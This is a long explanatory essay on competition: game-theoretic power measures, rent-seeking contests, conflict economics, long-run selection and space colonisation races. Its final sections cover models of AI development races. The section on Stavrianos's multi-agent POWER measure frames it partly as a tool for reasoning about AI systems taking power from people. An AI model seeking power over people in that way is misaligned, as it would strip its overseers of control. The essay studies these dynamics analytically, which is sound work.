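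The figures depend on how many options each player has. Losing an option helped its owner most often when both players had many options, such as six each, and seldom when the owner had many and the other player had few. The other player was especially likely to benefit from the owner's loss if it had many options itself.

Averaging over equilibria also affects the result, as the game of chicken shows. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve they get 3 each, if only one swerves that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4, and if neither swerves both get 0. There are three equilibria. In two of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and in the third both choose at random and get 2 on average. The simulation's method would average these and give each driver (4 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 2.3. If someone removes the first driver's steering wheel, the second has to swerve, so the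 first driver's payoff rises to 4 and the second's falls to 1. But if everybody already knew the first driver to be reckless, the second would have swerved anyway and removing the wheel would have changed nothing.

Chicken wasn't in the published results, which started with three options per player. A reader pointed this out and was told that games with two would be added. Another reader objected that the results must depend heavily on which games people actually face. This is the more serious problem, since real payoffs aren't random numbers. Trade usually offers both sides something, while war mostly destroys things. The simulation also counts how often a player gains but not how much. One third shouldn't be treated as an estimate for firms or governments, but the result suggests that harm to the owner isn't rare.

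### Measuring power when others choose too

The POWER measure of Turner and colleagues averages how well an agent could do across many goals, in a world that doesn't react. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extends it to several players, partly in order to reason about when AI systems would take power away from people. He first fixes a strategy for every player. A player's POWER is then the best average result it could get by changing its own strategy while all the others keep to theirs:

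POWER_i(σ) = E[max r_i(a, σ_−i)].

Here σ is the full list of strategies, σ_−i is the same list without player i's strategy, a is an action i could take, and r_i is the reward i can expect from it. The maximum runs over i's actions, and E averages over the goals i might have.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to a fixed total c. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWERs in such a game add up to at least c, and to exactly c only when their strategies form an equilibrium. This is because each player's best available result is at least as good as its actual result. Since the actual results add up to c, the best available results add up to at least c. The two sums are equal only when every player already gets its best available result, as happens in an equilibrium.

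In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the winner takes two coins and the players split them after a draw, so c is 2. Each player's only goal is to win coins.

| A's strategy | B's strategy | A's POWER | B's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always scissors | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Always rock | Random | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Random | Random | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, A could win every round by playing rock, and B could win every round by switching to paper. They can't both win, but each could win against the other's current play. Stavrianos gives the example of two chess beginners, either of whom would easily beat the other by playing perfectly. In the second row, B has learned to choose at random. B's average winnings rise from nothing to one coin per round, but B's POWER is still 2 because it depends on A's bad habit, not on B's skill. A's POWER drops from 2 to 1 because B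 no longer makes a mistake that A could exploit.

Skill makes power scarce because skilled players make fewer mistakes for their opponents to exploit. Poor players can gain POWER without anyone else losing any, but when everyone plays a constant-sum game perfectly, the total is fixed, so one player can gain only if another loses. One reader of the theorem found this rather obvious. Turner, who supervised Stavrianos, answered that he had at first wrongly expected the total to be the same however well people played.

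The result doesn't carry over directly to games where players can gain together. Stavrianos suspects that if everyone has identical goals, each player has as much POWER as it would in the best possible case. That also seems to require good coordination. Suppose two friends each get 2 from meeting at a good café, 1 from meeting at a bad one and 0 from missing each other. If both are heading for the bad café, neither can get more than 1 by changing plans alone, even though their goals are identical.

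Multi-agent POWER also misses the landowner's problem unless someone recalculates it after her partner responds. While his strategy is to build, her new right to seize the mill raises her POWER from 2 to 3. Once he decides to stay away, her POWER falls to 1. Turner acknowledges that the measure leaves out the advantage of committing first, as when a driver in chicken throws away the steering wheel. It also leaves out what players spend on becoming skilled, which contest theory studies. If learning to play at random costs each rock-paper-scissors player half a coin per round, two trained players each keep half a coin on average, while two beginners with the same luck would each have kept a whole coin.

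## Contests: how much of a prize is spent on winning it

The rock-paper-scissors players paid for training and still ended up with equal shares of the coins. Economists call this a contest, in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance or share of a prize and don't recover what they spend. Dissipation is the fraction of the prize's value that the rivals spend in total. If two firms each spend $30 million on lobbying for a licence worth $100 million, dissipation is 60%.

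The American economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that spending to win a monopoly licence is a cost to society. Economists had treated the licence holder's profit as a transfer from customers, not a loss. They had counted only the loss from sales that never happen because the monopolist's price is too high, known as the Harberger triangle. But the lawyers and lobbyists who fight over the licence could have been doing something useful instead. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison write in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* that in early versions of this theory, rivals spend exactly one dollar for each dollar they capture. If a licence brings $100 million in profit and the lost sales cost society $20 million, the total cost is then $120 million. The introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* notes that economists now call the added $100 million the "Tullock rectangle".

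### The lottery contest

In 1980 Tullock described a game in which dissipation can be calculated instead of assumed. It works like a raffle where each dollar buys one ticket. Suppose n equally able rivals want a prize worth V. If one of them spends x and the others spend Y in total, its chance of winning is x/(x + Y), and on average it nets

V·x/(x + Y) − x.

Another dollar raises its expected winnings by V·Y/(x + Y)², so it stops spending when this equals 1. If all the rivals spend the same amount, Y is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

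x = (n − 1)V/n².

The table applies this to the $100 million licence, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two rivals together spend half the prize, and ten together spend 90% of it. The formula also applies when rivals divide the prize, as the software firms divided their customers' budgets, because a firm that cares only about its average result values a quarter of the prize the same as a one-in-four chance of all of it.

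### Cheaper effort, and a rival that catches up

Suppose n firms compete for a prize worth V by writing lobbying reports, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the reports. If a report costs c, each firm writes (n − 1)V/(cn²) of them and spends (n − 1)V/n², which doesn't depend on c. If every firm gets a tool that halves c, each writes twice as many reports but spends and nets the same amount as before, and officials have twice as much to read.

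A firm that gets the tool alone does much better. When two firms compete, each firm's chance of winning is proportional to the other's cost, so firm A, which has the tool, wins two thirds of the time. Each firm nets the prize, V, times the square of its chance of winning, so A nets four ninths of the prize and B one ninth. The table measures effort in units that cost $1 million without the tool, and money in millions of dollars.

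| | Effort (A, B) | Spending (A, B) | Net gain (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the tool | 25, 25 | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |
| Only A has it | 44, 22 | 22, 22 | 44, 11 |
| Both have it | 50, 50 | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |

Firm A's new ability is worth $19 million per contest until firm B gains it too. After that, it is worth nothing, and both firms do twice as much work for the same result.

B will catch up only if the tool is cheap enough. If it costs $10 million, buying it raises A's net gain from $25 million to $34 million when B goes without, and from $11 million to $15 million when B buys it too. Each firm is better off buying whatever the other does, so both buy and each ends up with $15 million instead of $25 million. At a price of $16 million, the first buyer still gains about $3 million but a second would lose about $2 million, so only one firm buys the tool and it keeps its lead. In this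 example, an advantage lasts if the price is low enough for one firm to profit from buying the tool but too high for the other to follow.

The two firms together spend slightly less when they are unequal, 44 instead of 50. In *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) report that earlier research usually found less total spending between unequal rivals. It also found that when one side grows stronger, its payoff rises and the other's falls. They add that the rival who values the prize less sometimes wins, a loss that dissipation does not measure.

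### When the highest spender always wins

In Tullock's lottery, a firm that spends half as much as its rival still wins a third of the time. In other contests, it wins less often. To allow for this, suppose that x dollars buy x^m tickets, where m is the decisiveness of the contest. Tullock's lottery has m = 1. With m = 3, the same firm wins only one time in nine.

Two equal rivals each spend mV/4, as long as m is no more than 2. Together they spend half the prize when m is 1 and all of it when m is 2. For m = 3 the formula gives a total of 150% of the prize, which can't be right, since either rival could spend nothing and lose nothing. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that when m is above 2, rivals choose their spending at random, and their total spending averages no more than the value of the prize, though people in experiments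 don't always spend what the theory predicts.

If decisiveness rises without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and everybody pays their bid. Economists use it to model lobbying, research races and promotions. Neither of two equal rivals can settle on a fixed bid. If one did, the other would bid slightly more, or nothing if the bid was too high to be worth beating. In equilibrium, each picks a bid at random between 0 and the value of the prize, V, with all amounts equally likely. A bid of x wins with probability x/V, so its expected winnings are x and its expected profit is zero. The average bid is V/2, so the two rivals together spend the whole value of the prize on average.

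In any one contest, the rivals may spend more or less than that. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, Baye, Kovenock and De Vries calculate that two rivals between them spend more than the prize is worth in half of their contests, and that this share falls to 44% as the number of rivals grows.

The same economists prove in *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1996) that a player stronger than all the others nets, on average, the difference between its own valuation of the prize and the next highest. They also show that a lower cost of effort is equivalent to a higher valuation. If only A has the tool that halves costs, A nets $50 million on average and B nets nothing. B stays out half the time, and total spending falls from $100 million to $50 million. A's lead is worth far more here than in the lottery. But if B gets the tool too, both net zero, so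 B would pay nothing just to catch up. Münster's *Contests with Investment* (2006) studies all-pay auctions in which rivals first decide how much to invest in lowering their costs.

Baye and colleagues also consider firms that lobby for a monopoly against a consumer group. With the earlier figures, a firm would gain $100 million from the monopoly and consumers would lose $120 million. If only one firm lobbies, the consumer group nets the $20 million difference on average and the firm nets nothing. The two sides spend about $92 million between them, and the consumers lose about 42% of the time.

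### New rivals

In the lottery, each rival nets V/n², which is always positive. If entry is free, newcomers therefore keep arriving, and total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

Suppose instead that each firm must first open an office for $1 million. Ten firms enter the contest for the $100 million licence. Each nets $1 million after lobbying, which just covers its office, so the firms keep none of the prize. If an office costs $3 million, five firms enter and each keeps $1 million. A sixth would reduce each firm's net gain before office costs to $2.8 million, which wouldn't cover an office. Entry doesn't always exhaust the prize, but here the five firms together keep only $5 million, or 5% of it.

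A government could limit the number of firms allowed to compete. Higgins and colleagues reply that firms would then lobby over the limit, which moves the problem to an earlier stage. In the all-pay auction, extra rivals don't change total spending if all are equally strong, because two rivals already spend, on average, as much between them as the prize is worth.

### Producing or fighting

The prize in these contests is fixed. Hirshleifer objected that the models leave out what the rivals could have produced with the resources they used to compete. In another family of models, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting, and the prize is everything the two sides produce.

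Suppose two neighbouring communities have 100 workers each. A worker can grow one sack of grain or join the fighters. The whole harvest is open to seizure, and each side's expected share depends on the number of fighters, with decisiveness m as before. If both sides have R workers and F of them fight, the harvest is 2(R − F). One more fighter raises a side's share by m/(4F), so it gains m(R − F)/(2F) sacks. The side also loses half a sack, its share of what the fighter would have grown. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

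F/R = m/(1 + m),

as in Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), *Economics of Conflict*. With m = 1, half of the workers fight and each side gets 50 sacks. Without any fighting, each would have had 100. The table shows what various new abilities do.

| Change | Workers who fight (A, B) | Sacks (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Both sides' weapons become twice as good | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
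| Both sides grow twice as much per worker | 50, 50 | 100, 100 |
| Decisiveness rises from 1 to 3 | 75, 75 | 25, 25 |
| Only A grows twice as much per worker | 44, 62 | 62, 88 |

Better weapons cancel out when both sides have them, as the lobbying tool did. Doubling the productivity of farming doubles what both sides consume, even though half the workers still fight, because it doubles the value of both a farmer's work and a seized harvest. So competition does not always consume the gains from productive capability, even when no law protects property. Greater decisiveness harms both sides because it gives each a stronger incentive to add fighters. Neither side can opt out, as a lobbyist could, because a community without fighters would lose its whole harvest.

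In the last row of the table, A improves its farming and gains, but B gains three times as much. A now gives up two sacks of grain for each fighter, so it puts fewer workers into fighting, while B puts in more because there is more to seize. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that an agent can have less power the more its resources are worth, if they are valued by how much they produce. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see a similar pattern in much of human history, when kings and knights lived well because they controlled violence, not because they produced much.

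Two sides may keep fighters even when they avoid war. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the harvest. Both sides would rather divide the grain than fight over it, but if they divide it according to their chances of winning a war, each still keeps 50 fighters to strengthen its position. They do better if each gets what it could expect from a war plus half of what the war would have destroyed. Each side then keeps only 44 fighters, so the harvest is larger and each gets 56 sacks.

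Real countries spend far less than half of their resources on fighting. World military spending was about 2.3% of world output in 2023, according to figures cited by Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*. One reason is presumably that most output can't be seized. If raiders can reach only a tenth of each harvest, the calculation with m = 1 gives 5% of workers as fighters instead of 50%. Whether an increase in ability is useful therefore depends heavily on how secure property is. Military spending is only part of the losses from conflict, because war also destroys output. One study that Skaperdas and Vaidya cite found that countries at war lost a cumulative 13% of output over ten years compared with similar countries.

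### The paradox of power

Suppose one community has 140 workers, the other has 60, and m = 1. Every farmer grows one sack of grain, so each worker sent to fight reduces the combined harvest by one sack. Both sides face this same loss and compete for the same harvest, so each chooses 50 fighters. That leaves 90 farmers in the larger community and 10 in the smaller one. They produce 100 sacks, and each community gets 50, although the larger one started with 70% of the workers.

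In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) gave that name to the tendency of weaker contenders to gain ground on stronger ones. The weaker side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting, because it loses less by cutting production and gains more by taking from the stronger side. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor.

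The sides don't always end up equal, however. With m = 1, a community with less than a third as many workers as its neighbour can't match the neighbour's fighters even if nobody farms. For example, if 180 workers face 20, all 20 fight, the larger side uses 43 fighters, and the smaller side gets 32% of the harvest. That is still far more than its 10% share of the workers. The larger side gains ground only if fighting is decisive enough:

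| Decisiveness | Larger side's share of the harvest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 93% |

The larger side started with 90% of the workers, so the paradox disappears at a decisiveness of about 3 in this example. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the side with more resources is also more likely to win if the sides dislike risk, or if each side's work makes the other's more productive. In those cases, the smaller side may still narrow the gap without reaching equality.

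Fighting can also leave both sides too poor to survive. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) concludes that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. For instance, if each of the equal communities needed 30 sacks, they could survive at a decisiveness of 1 but not at 3, where each gets only 25.

### Goods valued by rank

People may also compete for things whose value depends on others not having them, such as the house with the best view in town or a degree that impresses employers because few people hold it. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Economic growth can give everyone more food, but it can't put everyone in the top tenth of the class. Hirsch compared competition for these goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

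The economist Robert Frank argued from the 1980s onwards that people judge some purchases more than others by comparing them with what other people have. Many people would accept a smaller house if their neighbours' houses were smaller still, but few would accept a more dangerous job just because their neighbours' jobs were even more dangerous. Frank concluded that people spend too much on things that show their rank and too little on things such as safety and free time.

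Suppose ten equally able pupils compete for one scholarship, and their chances depend on how much tutoring they buy. If their families' incomes double and each family is willing to pay twice as much for the scholarship, total spending on tutoring also doubles. The extra spending buys no additional scholarships, though the families can still buy more of other things with the rest of their new income.

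Spending on a positional good isn't always wasted. When richer buyers bid up the price of the house with the best view, the seller receives the extra money. Bribes paid by rivals to a corrupt regulator also use up few real resources, although people may then compete to become regulators. Tutoring, by contrast, uses up the time of tutors and pupils.

Frank favoured taxing this kind of spending, and Tullock's formula shows why a tax might help. A tax that doubles the price of tutoring halves the amount families buy, but leaves their total spending and each pupil's chances unchanged. Half the money goes to the government, which can use it for something else. This works only if families can't switch to an untaxed way of competing, such as keeping their children up later to study.

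### Useful by-products and lasting advantages

Most of these models count effort only as a loss. Skaperdas and Vaidya therefore separate pure conflict, which brings outsiders no benefit, from contests that benefit them. Employees who compete for a promotion may get more work done for their firm, and athletes who train harder give spectators a better match.

Suppose two drug companies compete for a $100 million patent in Tullock's lottery. They spend $50 million between them and net $25 million each. If each dollar of their research also brings $2 of benefit to patients and other scientists, outsiders gain $100 million. The contest is then a large gain for society, even though it is involution among the companies, which lose half the prize by competing.

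By-products can also be harmful. Lawsuits and lobbying may help judges and politicians find out the truth, but Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that lobbying by tobacco and fossil fuel companies has produced deliberate misinformation. They also discuss military research, which contributed to computers and the internet, but argue that a government wanting civilian inventions could pay for civilian research directly. This seems right as advice to a government that can choose freely, though it doesn't show that governments would have spent as much on research without a rival to fear.

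The models also mostly treat each contest as a separate event, but the winner of a civil war may take over the army and the police, and so gain an advantage in the next fight. In *Fighting Against the Odds*, Mehlum and Moene (2006) show that this advantage can reverse the usual result that equal rivals fight hardest. As the advantage of holding office grows, victory becomes more valuable, because today's winner is also likely to win the next fight. Fighting may then intensify as the sides become less equal, and an unbalanced conflict can last a long time.

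## Long-run competition: whether selection uses up every surplus

Rivals in a single contest keep whatever they don't spend on winning. But if the contest goes on for generations, those that spend everything on winning may gradually replace the rest. Several writers have concluded that competition eventually removes whatever doesn't help competitors compete, possibly including leisure, art and happiness.

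The English economist Thomas Malthus gave an early version of this argument in 1798. Suppose a valley yields 10,000 sacks of grain a year, and its people raise more children whenever they get more than 5 sacks each. The population settles at 2,000. If a better plough doubles the harvest, each person gets 10 sacks at first, but the population then grows to 4,000 and each person's share falls back to 5.

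In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen found a similar pattern in fossils. Groups of species that had survived a long time seemed as likely to die out as newer ones. He suggested that a species' rivals, predators and parasites keep evolving too, so its improvements only help it keep up. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

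The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to the far future in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). If minds could copy themselves, those that spent nothing on enjoyment might multiply faster than those that spent something on it. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Once they have all done so, nobody is ahead and the thing they valued is gone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn’t Won*, counts fourteen such traps in Alexander's essay. In one, the only rats that survive are those that do nothing but compete and consume.

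### The premises

The general argument needs six premises:

1. Resources are limited, and competitors multiply until they use them all.
2. Competitors differ in how much they spend on things that don't help them compete, and their successors inherit these habits.
3. Competitors that spend less on such things do better.
4. Everyone who holds resources has to compete.
5. No single actor or agreement can stop the competition.
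6. The competition lasts long enough for small differences to add up.

Suppose one group reinvests all its surplus and grows by 3% a year, while another spends a tenth of its surplus on music and grows by 2.7%. If they start equal, the musical group is half the other's size after about 240 years. After 1,000 years, it has only 5% of their combined resources. As long as there is room to expand, though, it keeps growing and can spend more on music every year. It has to cut back only when total resources stop growing and the other group expands at its expense.

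### A simulated involution game

Simulations can show when high effort spreads. *Involution Game with Migration and Spatial Heterogeneity of Social Resources* (Li, Ge and Shi, 2026) places 2,000 agents on a grid of 10,000 squares. Each agent competes for resources on its own square and the four next to it. Each square has a fixed amount of resources, which the agents competing for it divide in proportion to their effort. For each square, low effort subtracts 0.1 from an agent's earnings and high effort subtracts 0.2. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random. The first may copy the second's effort level or move next to it, and is more likely to do so if the second is earning more.

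A simpler case with two agents and one square shows why high effort can spread. If the square is worth 1.5, the agents' net gains are as follows, with A's first:

| | B makes low effort | B makes high effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes low effort** | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| **A makes high effort** | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.55 |

High effort is the dominant choice, but when both agents choose it, each ends up 0.10 worse off than if both had chosen low effort. Doubling its effort gives an agent an extra sixth of the square whatever the other does, so doubling is worthwhile whenever the square is worth more than 0.6. An agent with no rival nearby gains nothing from extra effort.

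In the full simulation, the grid has two regions, which may differ in how much each square is worth. The results depend on the sum of these two values:

| Sum of the two values | If agents can't move | If agents can move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody makes high effort | High effort spreads widely only if one region is much richer |
| 3 | Nobody makes high effort | Nearly everyone makes high effort |
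| 5 | Nearly everyone makes high effort | Nearly everyone makes high effort |

Movement matters because agents crowd into the richer region and so face more rivals. How readily they move makes little difference, and the cost of effort matters more. With equal regions and a sum of 3, about three quarters of the agents make high effort when it costs 0.2, but fewer than 1% do when it costs 0.25. Wang and Szolnoki (2022), in *Involution game with spatio-temporal heterogeneity of social resources*, found that uneven resources can reduce high effort when resources are plentiful but increase it when they are modest.

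Li and colleagues assume that effort never creates resources, so their simulation can't be used to measure how much real effort is wasted. Competition in the simulation also leaves some surplus. In the two-agent case, if the square is worth 0.5, both agents make low effort and net 0.15 each. If it is worth 1.5, both make high effort and net 0.55 each. The richer square therefore leads to more involution but still leaves the agents with more. This is partly because they can't raise their effort above 0.2, but even in Tullock's lottery, where rivals can spend as much as they like, two equal rivals together keep half the prize.

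### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes a race to colonize space in which the frontrunners keep nothing. Colonists send seeds, craft that can build a new colony from local materials, to "oases" such as stars. Nobody can enforce property rights there, so whoever arrives first gets the oasis. The new colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds.

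Suppose the next oasis is 10 light-years away, the flight takes 100 years and one seed in 100 survives it. Colonists who wait 100 years before launching can send 1,000 seeds, of which ten survive, so they multiply tenfold in each generation and advance 10 light-years every 200 years. Colonists who wait only 50 years can send 100 seeds, of which one survives. They don't multiply, but they advance 10 light-years every 150 years, so they reach the new oases first. Colonists who launched even sooner would average less than one surviving seed and eventually die out.

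Hanson proves that at a stable frontier, on average only one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives. If more survived, some colonists could launch earlier or fly further and still keep up their numbers, and they would become the new frontier. Colonists also devote many resources to protecting their seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the risk per light-year raises the survival rate to one in a million, so a colony would use up to a million times as many resources to make each tougher seed.

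The colonists use up whatever supports fast growth and leave the rest, which he compares to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning tree trunks. Those who fall behind mostly keep chasing the frontier instead of settling.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He also notes that colonists can leave a few people behind with almost no loss of speed, so selection against this is weak. Those who stay could refill the abandoned region and defend it with few resources. This weakens the premise that competitors do better by devoting less to other things, because the advantage may be too small to matter.

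Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that the race would waste much. Hanson's seeds make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to work on. Sandberg's probes can cross vast distances in one flight, so there are few generations, and the competition may not last long enough for selection to use up the surplus. Faster probes need more energy, but the radius of the region that supplies it grows only with the cube root of the energy. A hundred-million-fold increase in energy per probe multiplies the radius by 464. Sandberg concludes that powering even a very fast expansion would use a tiny part of the resources within reach.

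He assumes that civilisations can turn matter into energy perfectly and that nobody can seize resources already claimed. He allows for exceptions. For example, rivals who have reached the maximum speed might launch enormous numbers of probes, each with a small chance of success, and early conflicts could waste a great deal.

Haste doesn't always win in his model either. In one example, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The first has more resources, leaves at once and takes 240 years. The second would take about 360 years if it left at once, but by gathering resources nearby first, it can arrive after 214 years, including the gathering time.

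### Competing now and spending later

Competitors with goals other than growth might also be able to grow first and pursue those goals later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this possibility in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, using the strategy-stealing assumption from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy works for others. If it holds, a civilisation that wants happy people could expand exactly as fast as one that wants paperclips, and create the happy people only after the race is over.

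This reply rejects the premise that successors inherit wasteful habits, since they can instead inherit a plan to compete now and spend later. The plan works only if the race ends, or at least slows down, before everything is used up. In space the race may end because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, at a limit Sandberg puts at about 15 billion light-years.

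Carlsmith worries mainly about what he calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose two civilisations race for 100 galaxies, each containing 100 units of resources. If both burn 10 units per galaxy to travel faster, each gets 50 galaxies and has 4,500 units left. Now suppose one of them is a locust that burns all 100 units per galaxy and gets 60 galaxies. The other still burns 10 per galaxy, so it gets 40 galaxies and keeps 3,600 units. If it copied the locust, it would get 50 galaxies but have no resources left.

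Two civilisations that both wanted to use the galaxies could agree to burn fewer resources. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such agreements, because neither side wants the waste. But a locust, which wants to burn resources quickly, has no reason to agree.

Copying can also fail for more ordinary reasons. The winning strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, and they may have to protect fragile humans or spend effort making sure their successors keep the same values. People who stop to think about what is good may also lose to people who don't.

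We can easily imagine values that would beat ours, as Carlsmith admits, but it is much harder to show that anyone will hold them. The outcome also depends on whether defence is easier than attack in space. One reader of the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that it will be, and so expects unchecked locusts to destroy only about 20% of the future's value, though Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about space warfare. He also suggests that even locusts would need intelligence, and perhaps consciousness if that comes with intelligence. So even if all six premises hold, some of what people value may survive competition.

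### Profits, birth rates and slack

Even perfect competition removes only the profit above a normal return, and buyers gain from the lower prices. If a loaf sells for $2 and is worth $5 to a customer, the customer gains $3. Owners of scarce land can also keep earning rent. The objection is that not everyone who holds resources has to compete, since customers can spend their $3 on anything they like. Selection could still use up their surplus over many generations if families that spent their savings on having more children came to outnumber the rest.

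So far, population growth has not used up the surplus as Malthus feared. Bostrom (2009) explains that the economy grew faster and the population more slowly than Malthus had expected. Over the previous three decades, the world economy had grown by about 3% a year and the population by just over 1%, so income per person had risen by nearly 2% a year. Birth rates had fallen sharply in rich countries, contrary to the premise that competitors multiply until they use everything.

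Bostrom adds that human evolution takes many generations to change behaviour. In the earlier example, if the musical group spent only a hundredth of its surplus on music, it would take about 2,400 years to fall to half the other group's size. Laws, technology and tastes would probably change many times before then, and the habits that succeed might change too. The objection is that the competition doesn't last long enough under the same conditions. It is weaker for minds that can copy themselves, since they could pass through many generations in a year.

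Slack, meaning resources that an actor doesn't commit to competing, can also help a group survive. If a village turns every spare sack of grain into more people, it may have to eat its seed corn after a bad harvest and have nothing left to plant. A village with a reserve grows more slowly but gets through the bad year. Suppose one group grows by 3% a year but loses half its members in each disaster, while another grows by 2.7% and loses none because it has reserves. In the long run, the slower group ends up larger if disasters strike more often than about once every 240 years.

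So competitors don't always do better by spending less on other things. But disasters favour only slack that helps competitors survive them. Selection would preserve the village's grain store, but probably not its orchestra, unless the musicians could help with the harvest.

### Stopping the race

Competition would also stop using up the surplus if somebody could end it. Alexander lists coordination, spare resources and physical limits among the forces that hold these traps back, but he expects technology to weaken all of them. Bostrom argued in 2004 that a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could prevent harmful evolution. A singleton might be a government, a dominant power or an effective set of shared rules. Sandberg's model suggests one way a dominant power could arise. If two groups start from the same place with mature technology and can see each other's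 plans, the one with more resources can reach every target first.

Hanson argues that while the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, richer and more advanced forces can overtake colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows and enough varied colonists are far away, threats and rewards from the centre can't reach them in time to matter. An agreement would therefore have to be in force before the colonists spread out.

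Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least to keep locust-like values from gaining power. But such limits might have to cover reproduction, military power and even new technology. The authority enforcing them could become tyrannical or incompetent, and could stop people from learning and experimenting. A society that had given up competing would also be vulnerable to any locusts that arrived from elsewhere, though Carlsmith guesses that no aliens are close enough to reach us.

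## Models of AI development races: how much speed and danger rivalry adds

Developers of advanced AI face the space colonists' problem on a shorter timescale, because going faster helps them win but may destroy what they are competing for. Models of this race grew out of economists' work on patent races. Suppose the first firm to launch a product gets a patent worth $60 million. Launching would cost $100 million today, and $10 million less with each year of waiting. A firm without rivals could launch after eight years for $20 million and make a $40 million profit. If it has a rival, each firm wants to launch just before the other as long as the patent is worth more than the launch costs. One of them therefore launches after four years, when the cost has fallen to $60 million, and makes no profit. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, traces this kind of result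 to the 1980s. Later work found that both firms may hold back at first if the technology is uncertain enough. In these models a firm can lose only its own money, while a careless AI developer could also harm its rivals and everyone else.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which all the teams share the danger of a disaster. Each team has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s builds the first powerful AI. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

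Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.3 and 0.9, and each would dislike the other's success as much as a disaster. Losing would be as bad as a disaster for the weaker team, so it drops all precautions and scores 0.9. The stronger team can still win with a safety level just under 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, the chance would be 90%. If each team instead valued the other's success half as much as its own, the stronger team could use a safety level of 0.8 with the same 0.4 lead, because the weaker team would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly.

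Extra teams raise the danger because they shrink the typical lead. If the teams are fully hostile and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

Information also raises the chance of disaster. Two such teams that know nothing about capabilities, even their own, both choose full safety. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, which doesn't make up for the added risk. If each team knows its own capability, the average chance of disaster is 33%, and if each also knows the other's, it is 42%. A team that knows the race is close can see that it has to cut corners to win.

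This last result depends on even the smallest lead deciding the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) includes luck in its model. Teams that learn they are close still cut corners, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less. When a small lead matters less, the second effect can be larger, so openness about progress may make the race safer.

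### What a laboratory counts and what it ignores

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to calculate how much speed and danger rivalry adds. In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power between serving customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Safety research always gets 5%, each laboratory chooses the share for capability research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

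The danger is expressed as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Part of it comes from having a powerful model at all, and part from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. At the baseline rate, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. A slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it is also exposed to that stage's hazard for longer. With Gan's baseline numbers, the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes development safer.

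A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If none occurs, one of them wins a prize worth half of the industry's final value, and all three share the other half equally. Each month that a laboratory arrives ahead of a rival raises its odds of beating that rival by about 8%, so a laboratory a year ahead of both rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third.

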